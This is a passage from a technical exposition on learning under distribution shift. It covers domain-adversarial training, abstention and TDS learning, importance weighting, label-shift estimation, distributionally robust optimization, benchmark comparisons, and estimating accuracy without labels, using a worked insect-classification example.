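The bound suggests a training method. If a network computes features whose distribution is the same in both domains, the divergence between the features is zero, and the developer then only needs a low source error. Domain-adversarial training, which Ganin and colleagues published in 2016 as DANN, does this with three networks. A feature extractor g turns a photograph into a feature vector, a classifier c predicts the species from that vector, and a discriminator q tries to tell from the same vector which domain the photograph came from. With L_label for the classifier's loss on source labels and L_domain for the discriminator's loss, training solves

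$$\min_{g,\,c}\;\max_{q}\;\big[L_{\text{label}}(c\circ g) - \beta\,L_{\text{domain}}(q\circ g)\big]$$

The discriminator learns to separate the domains, while the extractor learns features that make this hard but still support classification. The training program reverses the sign of the discriminator's gradient before passing it to the extractor.

Such training lowers both source error and divergence, but λ also depends on the features and can rise. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a single measurement x. Source values are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and their label is 1 above −½. Target values are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and their label is 1 below 1½. The rule "1 if x lies between −½ and 1½" is right everywhere, so λ is 0. If the extractor adds 1 to negative values and subtracts 1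 from positive ones, both domains lie evenly between 0 and 1, and the divergence is zero. But source inputs now have label 1 above ½, and target inputs have it below ½. Every classifier is therefore wrong at each point in exactly one of the domains, so λ is 1, and a perfect source classifier is always wrong on the target.

Covariate shift held for the original measurements because no value occurred in both domains, but it does not hold for the features because the extractor maps inputs with different labels to the same point. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) attributes an unobservable part of the target error to this loss of information. For instance, if the new lamp changes colours, the extractor may discard colour to make the data from the two rivers look alike. This adds no errors in the first river if leg length separates the species there, but colour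 may be the only reliable feature in the second.

A change in class frequencies makes the failure unavoidable. Suppose stoneflies are 10% of the insects in the first river and 50% in the second. If the features match perfectly, any classifier that uses them predicts "stonefly" equally often in both rivers. Its error in each river is at least the difference between the predicted and the true share of stoneflies, so the two errors add up to at least 40 percentage points. A classifier that is perfect on the source therefore errs on at least 40% of the target. Zhao and colleagues prove a general version for two classes, which also covers imperfect matching:

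$$R_S + R_T \ge \tfrac12\Big(d_{\text{JS}}(\text{labels}) - d_{\text{JS}}(\text{features})\Big)^2$$

Here d_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the source and target distributions, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The inequality applies when the labels differ between source and target at least as much as the features do. In the stonefly example with perfectly matched features, the inequality gives only 7.3%, so it can be far from the best possible bound.

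Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to transfer between three datasets of digits, MNIST, USPS and SVHN, whose class frequencies differ. In all four transfers, target accuracy rose for fewer than 10 iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. The decline fits the theorem, but the experiment doesn't exclude other causes, such as the loss of useful features. A developer without target labels would not see the peak, so they would not know when to stop training.

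### Abstaining on individual inputs

In all these results, the classifier must answer for every input. If it may refuse, some guarantees hold no matter how the target distribution differs from the source. The simplest refusal rule is to predict only when all hypotheses in H that fit the labelled data agree. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) traces this strategy to earlier work on selective classification and active learning. If H contains the true labelling rule, that rule is among the hypotheses that agree, so the prediction is never wrong. Among all strategies that are never wrong, this one refuses least often.

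Suppose mayflies are shorter than midges, and the training data's longest mayfly measures 7.2 mm and its shortest midge 7.3 mm. The rule then abstains only between those lengths. Among n + 1 specimens from the source, only the longest mayfly and the shortest midge could fall into the gap left by the other n, so by exchangeability a new source specimen falls into the gap with probability at most 2/(n + 1). With 999 training specimens, this bound is 0.2%. The rule fails for a slightly richer H. Suppose midges are the insects whose length lies in some unknown interval, and the training data contain no midges. A very short interval around any new length still fits the data, so the rule abstains on every length absent from the training data.

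*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by allowing a small error and using the unlabelled test inputs. Their learner receives labelled source examples and an arbitrary set of test inputs, and returns a classifier that abstains on some of those inputs. For any H of finite VC dimension that contains the true rule, they guarantee low error on the test inputs and a low abstention rate on the source distribution. No earlier guarantee of this kind covered even a class as simple as intervals on a line. Later papers call the setting PQ learning, after the source distribution P and the target distribution Q.

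A procedure of the following kind shows why this is possible:

1. Choose a hypothesis h that fits all the labelled source examples.
2. Search H for another hypothesis that also fits them but disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only inputs that the procedure still accepts.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree, and repeat the search until it finds no such hypothesis.

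The true rule is in H and fits the source examples, so it is one of the candidates. Once the search fails, the true rule can disagree with h on at most a share ε of the test inputs, so h misclassifies at most that share. Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so at ε = 5% there are fewer than 20 rounds. Few source inputs are removed, because every hypothesis found in the search agrees with h on all n source examples and therefore, for large n, on nearly all other source inputs.

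The guarantee of Goldwasser and colleagues holds even if an adversary with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the system picks the test inputs. The labels of those inputs must still follow the true rule. A specimen of an unseen species has no correct label on the classifier's list, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the classifier abstains in deployment. If every photograph from the second river is unlike those from the first, it may abstain on all of them. For a given abstention region, its abstention rate in deployment can exceed the source rate by at most the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of inputs. This difference is small only if the shift is small.

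The algorithm is efficient only if the developer can quickly find the hypothesis in H that makes the fewest mistakes on any given dataset (empirical risk minimization). For many hypothesis spaces, nobody knows a fast way to do this. Later work proved that PQ learning is equivalent to reliable agnostic learning. Computer scientists believe this problem takes more than polynomial time even for conjunctions, which are rules of the form "has feature A and feature B".

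### Accepting or refusing the whole target sample

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, move the refusal from single inputs to the whole deployment. Their learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. It either rejects, or accepts and returns a classifier. A TDS learner, as they call it, must meet two requirements when the true rule is in H:

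- **Soundness.** With probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, the classifier's target error is at most ε.
- **Completeness.** If the inputs have the same distribution in both domains, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Completeness rules out a learner that always rejects, but it applies only when the training and target input distributions are identical. For any other target distribution, the learner may accept or reject. Acceptance proves only that any differences between the two distributions matter little for the returned classifier. Proving that the distributions are the same would take a number of examples exponential in the number of features, even in simple cases.

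The test can compare moments, which are averages of products of features, such as mean length, mean squared length, or the mean of length times width. The learner rejects if any target moment up to a fixed degree is far from the corresponding source moment. Otherwise it fits a degree-k polynomial p to the source labels, coded as −1 and +1, and returns the sign of p.

The proof requires two polynomials of degree k that sandwich the true rule f, with p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every x and a small average squared gap between them on the source. The sign of p is wrong only where p and f differ by at least 1, so

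$$R_T \le \mathbb{E}_T\big[(p-f)^2\big] \le 2\,\mathbb{E}_T\big[(p-p_{\text{down}})^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_T\big[(p_{\text{up}}-p_{\text{down}})^2\big]$$

The right-hand side no longer contains the true rule. Both remaining terms are averages of polynomials, which depend on the distribution only through its moments, so if the moments match, the terms are almost the same on the source and the target. On the source, the second term is small by assumption, and the first is small because p and p_down both fit the labels closely. The sandwich has to hold at every x because the target inputs may lie anywhere.

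A linear classifier accepts a halfspace, the set of inputs on one side of a flat boundary. Polynomials approximate halfspaces poorly. If the source inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution with d features, the polynomial's degree must grow roughly as 1/ε², and the running time roughly as d^(1/ε²). When the true rule is a halfspace, Klivans and colleagues reduce the exponent to the order of log(1/ε) by treating two cases separately. At ε = 5%, ignoring constants, the exponent falls from 400 to 3.

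If the source sample contains both labels, the boundary isn't too far from the centre of the data, and the learner can locate it very accurately. Only inputs close to the estimated boundary remain uncertain, and the learner accepts if few target inputs are among them. If nearly all source examples have the same label, say "midge", the boundary is so far out that the learner cannot locate it. It can still check that few target inputs lie that far out, because moments limit how much probability a distribution can have far from its centre. If the fourth moment in some direction is 3, as for a standard Gaussian, Markov's inequality gives

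$$P(|z|>4) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[z^4]}{4^4} = \frac{3}{256} \approx 1.2\%$$

for any distribution, Gaussian or not. With the eighth moment, which is 105, the limit falls to 0.16%. The learner can then safely call everything a midge.

The table gives running times for some of the hypothesis spaces in the paper. "Agnostic" means that no rule in the space has to be perfect, and Õ hides logarithmic factors.

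| Hypothesis space | Source inputs | Setting | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Isotropic log-concave (includes the Gaussian) | Agnostic | Polynomial in d/ε |
| All halfspaces | Standard Gaussian | True rule in H | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| All halfspaces | Standard Gaussian, or uniform on {−1, 1}^d | Agnostic | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform on {−1, 1}^d | Agnostic | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

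TDS learning is sometimes much slower than ordinary learning. For convex sets with Gaussian inputs, ordinary learning takes time exponential in about √d, but Klivans and colleagues prove that any TDS learner needs time exponential in d.

### Neural networks and the work of 2026

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to networks that predict a number, such as an insect's body mass. If the learner accepts, the root-mean-square error on the target is at most the lowest source error of any network in the class, plus λ (now also measured as root-mean-square error), plus ε. The method requires no assumption about the target inputs. For the fastest algorithms, the source inputs must lie within a ball of radius 1 and be hypercontractive, which roughly means that rare extreme values don't dominate the averages of polynomials.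 Without this condition, the test might reject even when there is no shift. The method also works for unbounded inputs with thin enough tails, but more slowly. The labels in both domains must have some bounded moment above the second, and the paper proves that a condition of this kind is necessary.

In the table, M is an upper limit on the size of the labels, k is the number of neurons in the first hidden layer, and t is the depth. The networks' other parameters have to stay below constants.

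| Network | Running time for bounded source inputs |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer, sigmoid activation | Polynomial in d, M and 1/ε |
| A single ReLU neuron | Polynomial in d and M, times 2^O(1/ε) |
| Sigmoid network of depth t | Polynomial in d and M, times 2^O((log 1/ε)^(t−1)) |
| Network of depth t with 1-Lipschitz activations | Polynomial in d and M, times 2^Õ(k√k·2^(t−1)/ε) |

The first row is practical in principle, but the last is far from feasible for an image network. With depth 2, 100 neurons and ε = 0.05, the exponent in the last row is about 40,000 before constants. The guarantee also covers only the function that the learner returns, which it computes by a form of polynomial regression, so a laboratory cannot apply the test to a deep network it has already trained by the usual methods.

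*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that refusing single inputs and refusing a whole sample are equally hard if the algorithm must work for every source distribution. A TDS learner that rejects the target but would have accepted the source distinguishes the two slightly. The proof combines many such weak distinguishers into a rule that decides separately whether to refuse each input. Known hardness results for PQ learning therefore also apply to TDS learning, even for halfspaces whose two classes are separated by a margin. Efficient TDS learners thus need assumptions about the source distribution, such as the Gaussian one above, and a laboratory has to check whether its photographs satisfy them.

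With such assumptions, the two kinds of refusal are becoming easier to achieve together. For hypercontractive inputs, *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) requires only a small average gap between the sandwiching polynomials, instead of a small average squared gap. This weaker requirement is enough for PQ learning and for tolerant TDS learning, in which the learner must also accept small shifts. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a different standard for the error of an accepted classifier. Meeting this standard is computationally at least as hard as agnostic learning without shift. For halfspaces with Gaussian inputs, a large family of algorithms therefore needs time of at least d to a power of order 1/ε².

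### Changed labels and harmless shifts

A test that looks only at inputs can't detect a change in the labelling rule. In the example with the swapped codes, the two rivers produce identical photographs, so the learner must accept to satisfy completeness, and the accepted classifier is wrong every time. This doesn't violate soundness, which assumes a single true rule for both domains. In the agnostic setting, the target error is guaranteed to be at most a constant times λ, plus ε, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no TDS learner can avoid a term proportional to λ. Allowing refusal therefore replaces the assumption of small divergence with a test, but the laboratory must still assume that λ is small and defend that assumption on biological grounds.

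The opposite mistake is to refuse a target on which the classifier would have done well. Suppose the new lamp makes every photograph brighter, but the species depends only on body shape. A test that compares all low-degree moments rejects because the mean brightness has changed, although the error has not. It may also reject if the second river contains only large, typical specimens that are easier to identify than those in the first. A test that counts target inputs near the estimated boundary would accept these specimens, so the rate of needless refusals depends on the test as well as the shift.

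Completeness does not prevent the refusal here, because it applies only when the input distributions are identical, and two rivers never produce identical ones. A tolerant learner must accept small shifts, but the lamp affects every photograph, so this shift is large by any measure that includes brightness. Removing brightness from the features would prevent the refusal, but the laboratory would then be assuming that brightness carries no information about the species, which it cannot confirm using unlabelled photographs from the second river.

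## Correcting for a known kind of shift and training for the worst case

A laboratory that knows which kind of shift it faces can often calculate the target error from labels it already has. If it knows only that the shift is limited in size, it can train for the worst shift within that limit. The impossibility theorems still apply, so each guarantee depends on an assumption that the laboratory cannot fully confirm from unlabelled photographs.

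### Reweighting under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, only the input densities p_S(x) and p_T(x) differ between source and target. Let ℓ be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by p_S(x) turns the target error into an average over the source:

$$\begin{aligned}
R_T(h) &= \sum_y\int \ell(h(x),y)\,P(y\mid x)\,p_T(x)\,dx\\
&= \sum_y\int \ell(h(x),y)\,P(y\mid x)\,p_S(x)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,dx
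= \mathbb{E}_S\big[w(x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The density ratio w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x) is the importance weight of x. With correct weights, the weighted share of mistakes on held-out source examples is an unbiased estimate of the target error.

Suppose lakes supply 90% of the source specimens and streams 10%, and each supplies half of the target specimens. The classifier errs on 2% of lake specimens and 20% of stream specimens, so its source error is 3.8%. Lake specimens get a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and stream specimens a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted error is 0.9 × 0.56 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 20% = 11%, which is the target error.

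Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends mostly on the few stream specimens. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]} = \frac{10{,}000}{0.9\cdot 0.56^2 + 0.1\cdot 5^2} \approx 3{,}600$$

*P3O* (2019) defines the effective sample size as the number of target examples that would give an equally good estimate, but the formula uses only the weights. In this example, most mistakes occur among the heavily weighted specimens, and calculating the variance directly shows that the 10,000 labels give an estimate only as precise as about 2,000 target labels would. Hoeffding's margin grows fivefold, from 1.4 to 6.8 percentage points, because a single mistake can now count as 5.

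Weights can also become extreme. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) gives an example in which a feature has a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in the source. If its variance in the target is above 2, the weights have infinite variance. Smaller changes compound across features. If the variance rises from 1 to 1.5 in each of 20 independent features, n/E_S[w²] is about 560 for 10,000 labels, and with 100 such features it is far below 1.

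### Estimating the weights

The laboratory can't count how often each possible photograph occurs the way it can count habitats. Estimating p_S and p_T separately and then dividing is unstable, because when p_S is tiny, a small error in it causes a large error in the ratio. Most methods therefore estimate the ratio directly.

One method trains a domain discriminator on equal numbers of source and target photographs. If the discriminator gives a photograph a probability q(x) of coming from the target, its weight is q(x)/(1 − q(x)), so a probability of 80% means a weight of 4. The weights are accurate only if these probabilities are. Kernel mean matching instead chooses weights that make the weighted source averages of many functions of x match the target averages. KLIEP, another method that Kouw and Loog describe, maximizes the average of log w(x) on target inputs while keeping the average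 weight on the source at 1.

Least-squares importance fitting minimizes the squared error between the estimated weight v(x) and the true weight w(x). The true weight is unknown, but it drops out of every term that depends on v:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[(v-w)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_S[v^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_T[v] + \text{constant}$$

The middle term uses the fact that E_S[vw] = E_T[v]. The laboratory can measure both averages without labels.

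According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much existing work assumes that the ratio is bounded or known exactly. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) points out that estimated weights can match the target averages and still be very large on rare source examples. Clipping large weights reduces the variance but adds bias. If the laboratory caps the stream weight at 3, its estimate of the target error falls from 11% to 7%.

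Weighting fails when the target contains inputs that the source never had. Suppose a fifth of the target specimens come from bogs, which are absent from the source, and lakes and streams supply 40% each. The weighted error is 0.4 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 8.8%, but the true error could be anything from 8.8% to 28.8%, depending on the error rate on bog specimens. The correct weights average 0.8 on the source instead of 1, a sign that a fifth of the target is missing from the source. Methods that force the average weight to be 1 remove this sign. Rescaling the weights to average 1 gives an estimate of 11%, which is the error on the lake and stream specimens alone.

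### Weighted training

A developer can also train the model by minimizing the weighted loss, but this doesn't always help. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of problems in which the model family contains the true P(y | x), unweighted training is optimal up to a constant factor. Weighting is useful when no model in the family fits everywhere, because it makes the model fit best where target inputs are common.

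Deep networks are usually flexible enough to fit every training example, which leaves no mistakes to reweight. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that weights affect such networks early in training, but the effect then fades. L2 regularization and batch normalization restored some of it, while dropout did not. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove that a broad family of reweighting methods, including several for worst-case training, produces nearly the same overparameterized model as ordinary training. These results do not affect the use of weights to estimate error on held-out data.

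### Black-box shift estimation under label shift

Under label shift, the weight depends only on the class. It equals q(y)/p(y), where p and q are the class frequencies in the source and the target. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, show how to estimate q from the predictions of any fixed classifier. Each class looks the same as before, so the classifier makes the same mistakes on it at the same rates. For k classes and a predicted label ŷ,

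$$P_T(\hat y = i) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_S(\hat y = i \mid y = j)\; q(j)$$

The laboratory gets the left-hand side by counting the predictions on unlabelled target photographs. It measures the probabilities on the right, which form the confusion matrix, on held-out labelled source photographs. That leaves k equations with k unknown frequencies.

Suppose a detector flags 90% of stoneflies and 20% of other insects, and it flags 55% of the target specimens. The share q of stoneflies then satisfies

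$$0.9q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.55 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{0.35}{0.7} = 50\%$$

If stoneflies were 10% of the source, the detector's error rate was 19% there and is 15% in the target. The detector must flag the two classes at different rates, but it doesn't need to be accurate. Dividing by 0.7 turns an error of one percentage point in the flagged share into an error of 1.4 points in the estimate of q. With a detector that flags 50% of stoneflies and 45% of other insects, the same one-point error would become 20 points, and a detector that flags both equally often provides no information about q.

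With more classes, the confusion matrix must be invertible, meaning that two different mixes of classes never produce the same predictions. Lipton and colleagues expect this when the classifier predicts each class more often for its own members than for those of any other class. That is enough for three classes but not for four, as these invented percentages show:

| Prediction | True A | True B | True C | True D |
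|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 0 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| D | 30 | 30 | 20 | 40 |

An even mix of A and B produces predictions of 20% A, 20% B, 30% C and 30% D, and so does an even mix of C and D. A classifier that is right more than half the time on every class always has an invertible confusion matrix.

For n labelled source examples and m unlabelled target examples, Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimated weights ŵ satisfy

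$$\lVert \hat w - w\rVert^2 \le \frac{C}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2\log n}{n} + \frac{k\log m}{m}\right)$$

with probability at least 1 − 3kn⁻¹⁰ − 2km⁻¹⁰, provided that n > 80 log(n)/σ². C is a constant, and σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of joint frequencies P_S(ŷ = i, y = j). It is close to zero if the classifier confuses some classes or if a class is rare. For a perfect classifier, σ is the frequency of the rarest class, so if that frequency is 1%, the theorem requires about 13 million source labels. Lipton and colleagues recommend training data with equal class frequencies where possible.

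*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes two other methods for estimating the class frequencies. RLLS penalizes weights far from 1, and MLLS uses predicted probabilities to find the most likely frequencies. All of these methods need labelled examples of every target class, so a new species requires the open-set methods described earlier. When covariate shift and label shift both hold, *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes label-shift methods as often preferable, because a few class frequencies are easier to handle than a ratio over all possible photographs.

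### Testing the assumed kind of shift

The laboratory can test the label shift assumption without target labels. Suppose stoneflies average 12 mm long and other insects 6 mm. If half the target specimens are stoneflies, the target should average 9 mm under label shift. An average of 11 mm in a large sample would refute the assumption. Lipton and colleagues propose a general version of this test, which reweights the source by the estimated class weights and compares the averages of many features with those in the target.

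Passing this test does not prove label shift. Suppose stoneflies are still 10% of the insects, but a new lamp causes the detector to flag 51% of the others. It again flags 55% of all specimens, although its error is now 47% instead of 15%. The average length would reveal this change, because it would be 6.6 mm instead of 9 mm. But if every feature in the unlabelled data has the distribution that label shift predicts, no test on those data can rule out a change in the classes themselves.

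Covariate shift is even harder to test, because any change in unlabelled photographs is compatible with an unchanged P(y | x). A small labelled sample from the target helps. If the error on stream specimens is still 20%, the classifier should make about 40 mistakes on 200 target stream specimens, with a standard deviation of 5.7. Sixty mistakes would be strong evidence that something other than the share of streams has changed. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) provides formal tests that compare kinds of shift. Kouw and Loog consider adaptation to concept shift impossible without target labels.

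### Guarding against any shift of limited size

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) doesn't require the direction of the shift. The developer chooses a set U of possible target distributions and trains for the worst of them:

$$\min_h\;\max_{Q\in U}\;\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]$$

If the target belongs to U, its error is at most the worst-case error over U. If it doesn't, nothing is guaranteed.

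One choice for U is a divergence ball around the source. A chi-squared ball of radius ρ contains every reweighting of the source with E_S[(w − 1)²] ≤ ρ. For any Q in it, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$R_Q - R_S = \mathbb{E}_S\big[(w-1)(\ell-R_S)\big] \le \sqrt{\rho\,R_S(1-R_S)}$$

In the lake and stream example, the source error is 3.8%, the target error is 11%, and the real shift has E_S[(w − 1)²] = 1.78. The guarantee depends on the radius:

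| Radius ρ | Worst-case error (%) | Contains the real shift? |
|---:|---:|---|
| 0.1 | 9.8 | No |
| 1.78 | 29.3 | Yes |
| 10 | 64.3 | Yes |

The smallest radius gives a bound below the target error. The radius of 1.78 gives a correct bound, but it is nearly three times the true error because the worst case puts extra weight on the misclassified specimens themselves rather than on streams in general. Some common divergence balls also don't help with new inputs. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) notes that they exclude any distribution with inputs that the original one could not produce.

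A Wasserstein ball can include distributions with new inputs. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance the inputs must move to turn one into the other. Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes, and the specimens' lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 2 mm from its threshold. A miscalibrated camera that adds 0.1 mm to every length pushes at most 5% of specimens over the threshold. A ball that contains this shift needs a radius of 0.1 mm, but the worst distribution in that ball moves only the specimens nearest the threshold and can push about 32% of all specimens across. *Partition-based Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport with Order Cone Constraints* (2019) warns that using only a Wasserstein ball to define the set of distributions may lead to excessively costly solutions.

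*Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) interprets the radius of the Wasserstein ball as the threshold of a hypothesis test, chosen so that the ball contains the distribution behind the sample with a given confidence. This protects against an unlucky sample from the source, but not against a new lamp, because the lamp's effect doesn't depend on the sample size.

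### Named groups

Group DRO replaces the ball with a list of groups and minimizes the error of the worst one. That error is an upper bound on the error for any mix of the groups. The classifier in the example errs on 20% of stream specimens, so its error is at most 20% for every mix of lakes and streams. Group DRO would instead select a classifier that errs on 6% of specimens in both habitats, even though this raises the source error from 3.8% to 6%.

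*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports an income-prediction test in which accuracy on the worst group was 8% with ordinary training, 3% with standard DRO and 56% with Group DRO. Standard DRO failed at every radius tested. The paper's own method, which also allows for uncertainty about the distribution within each group, reached 61%.

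The choice of groups matters as much as the choice of a ball's radius. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), some groupings made worst-group accuracy lower than it was with no correction. The bound also assumes that the distribution within each group doesn't change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the composition of the minority group in a dataset of faces, and the worst-group accuracy of one leading method dropped by about 34.7%. Stream specimens from a different season could cause the same problem for the laboratory.

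### Comparisons with ordinary training

Much of the evidence on real shifts comes from domain generalization, where the learner has labelled data from several domains but no data at all from the target. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built the DomainBed testbed and trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets. They compared eight specialized methods with ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimizes the average loss over all training domains. ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy on the target domains, and the best specialized method, CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across domains, averaged 67.2%.

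How a developer chooses a method's settings can matter more than the method. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which the same linear classifier is best in every domain. Colored MNIST suits it because the relation between colour and label differs between domains. IRM reached 70.2% on this dataset and ERM 58.5% when their settings were tuned on labelled data from the hidden domain. When the settings were tuned only on the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. IRM's advantage therefore depended on labels that a developer would not have.

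*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts from real applications. The table shows four of them: animals at new camera traps (iWildCam), tumours at a new hospital (Camelyon17), land use in later satellite images (FMoW), and toxic comments that mention different demographic groups (CivilComments). The first column gives ERM's performance without the shift or, for CivilComments, its average performance over all comments.

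| Dataset and measure (%) | ERM, no shift | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| FMoW, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| CivilComments, worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

Group DRO clearly helped only on CivilComments, where the training data contained every group and identified its members. The other three datasets involve new cameras, a new hospital or later years, which may not resemble any mix of the training groups. CORAL and IRM improved results on CivilComments because the network saw more examples of the minority group. Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which shift caused a large drop in performance and left out others on which it did not, so these drops are not typical of deployment.

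More recent tests with similar networks give little reason to change this assessment. IB-ERM, a method from 2021, had a published accuracy of 56.4% on TerraIncognita, DomainBed's camera-trap dataset. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran it and reported 50.3%, compared with 49.0% for ERM. On OfficeHome, which shows everyday objects in four visual styles, IB-ERM scored 65.6% and ERM 67.1%.

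### Large pretrained models

Broader pretraining has raised some scores far more than the specialized methods did. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured 85.7% accuracy for ERM with a ResNet-50. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier trained by ERM on features from a large CLIP model reached 98.6%, equal to the best specialized result the paper lists. Giving the classifier the domain of each image added 0.4 percentage points with a small CLIP model and nothing with the large one.

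Camera-trap images remain difficult. *SHED* (2026) reports that CLIP, given only the class names, averages 82.4% on OfficeHome but 33.4% on the camera-trap dataset TerraIncognita, well below the 49.0% of the rerun ResNet-50. Two standard methods that learn text prompts from labelled images raised CLIP's TerraIncognita average to between 47.0% and 50.4%, but one of them made CLIP worse on PACS.

High scores on the easier datasets may also be weak evidence of performance on new domains. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that data leakage often compromises such tests, because the pretraining data may already cover the supposedly new domain. An insect laboratory's images are probably closer to camera-trap photographs than to the cartoons in PACS in this respect, since few pictures on the internet come from the same device.

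Fine-tuning on labelled source data helps with such images, but it can damage what the model learned in pretraining. *WildIng* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuned CLIP models lose some of their ability to generalize and rely more on spurious correlations. On iWildCam and FMoW, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that CLIP did poorly without fine-tuning and much better with it. Its own method, meant to make fine-tuning more robust, had the best F1 score at new camera traps but only matched a simple L2 penalty on FMoW.

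## Estimating accuracy on deployment data without labels

A laboratory starting work on a second river may not know what kind of shift it faces, but it still wants to know how accurate its classifier is there. As before, it has labels only for photographs from the first river, some of which it held out of training. The classifier stays fixed, and the usual methods assume that the target contains only known classes. Most of these methods return an estimate, which can be too high or too low. One returns an upper bound on the error, but its proof relies on an assumption that the laboratory cannot confirm from unlabelled photographs.

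### Why no estimator works for every shift

The same data can be consistent with two shifts that give a classifier different errors. Suppose half the insects in the source data are stoneflies, and 90% of the stoneflies and 30% of the others are dark. A classifier that labels all dark insects, and only dark insects, as stoneflies has a source error of 20%. In the target data, 78% of the insects are dark.

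Under label shift, stoneflies must have risen to 80% of the catch, because 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. The target error is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. Under covariate shift, the classifier still misclassifies 25% of dark insects and 12.5% of pale ones, so the target error is 0.78 × 25% + 0.22 × 12.5% ≈ 22%. An estimator receives the same data in both cases, so its estimate must be wrong in at least one.

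*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example and proves that the data and the assumptions about the shift determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if they also determine the label probabilities of the target inputs. To see why, suppose two labelling rules both fit the data but differ on 30% of target inputs. A classifier that follows the first rule is 100% accurate if that rule is correct and 70% accurate if the second is, and the data can't show which is correct. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard in general as finding the best classifier for the target.

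This theorem covers every possible classifier, but deployed classifiers come from ordinary training. Practical estimators rely on regularities that researchers have observed in trained networks.

### Average thresholded confidence

The simplest estimator uses the classifier's average maximum softmax probability over the target photographs as its prediction of accuracy. This works if the classifier is calibrated on the target, meaning, for example, that it is right on 85% of the inputs to which it gives a probability of 85%. Networks calibrated on the source seldom stay calibrated on other data.

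Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the confidence scores only to rank inputs. Let s(x) be a confidence score, such as the maximum softmax probability or the negative entropy of the softmax output. ATC chooses the threshold t below which the share of source inputs equals the source error, and then takes the share of target inputs below t as its estimate of the target error:

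$$P_S\big(s(x)<t\big) = R_S(h), \qquad \hat R_T(h) = P_T\big(s(x)<t\big)$$

Suppose the classifier misidentifies 100 of 1,000 held-out source specimens, an error rate of 10%. The laboratory sets t just above the 100th-lowest confidence score among these specimens. If 24% of the target photographs score below t, ATC predicts a target error rate of 24%, or an accuracy of 76%.

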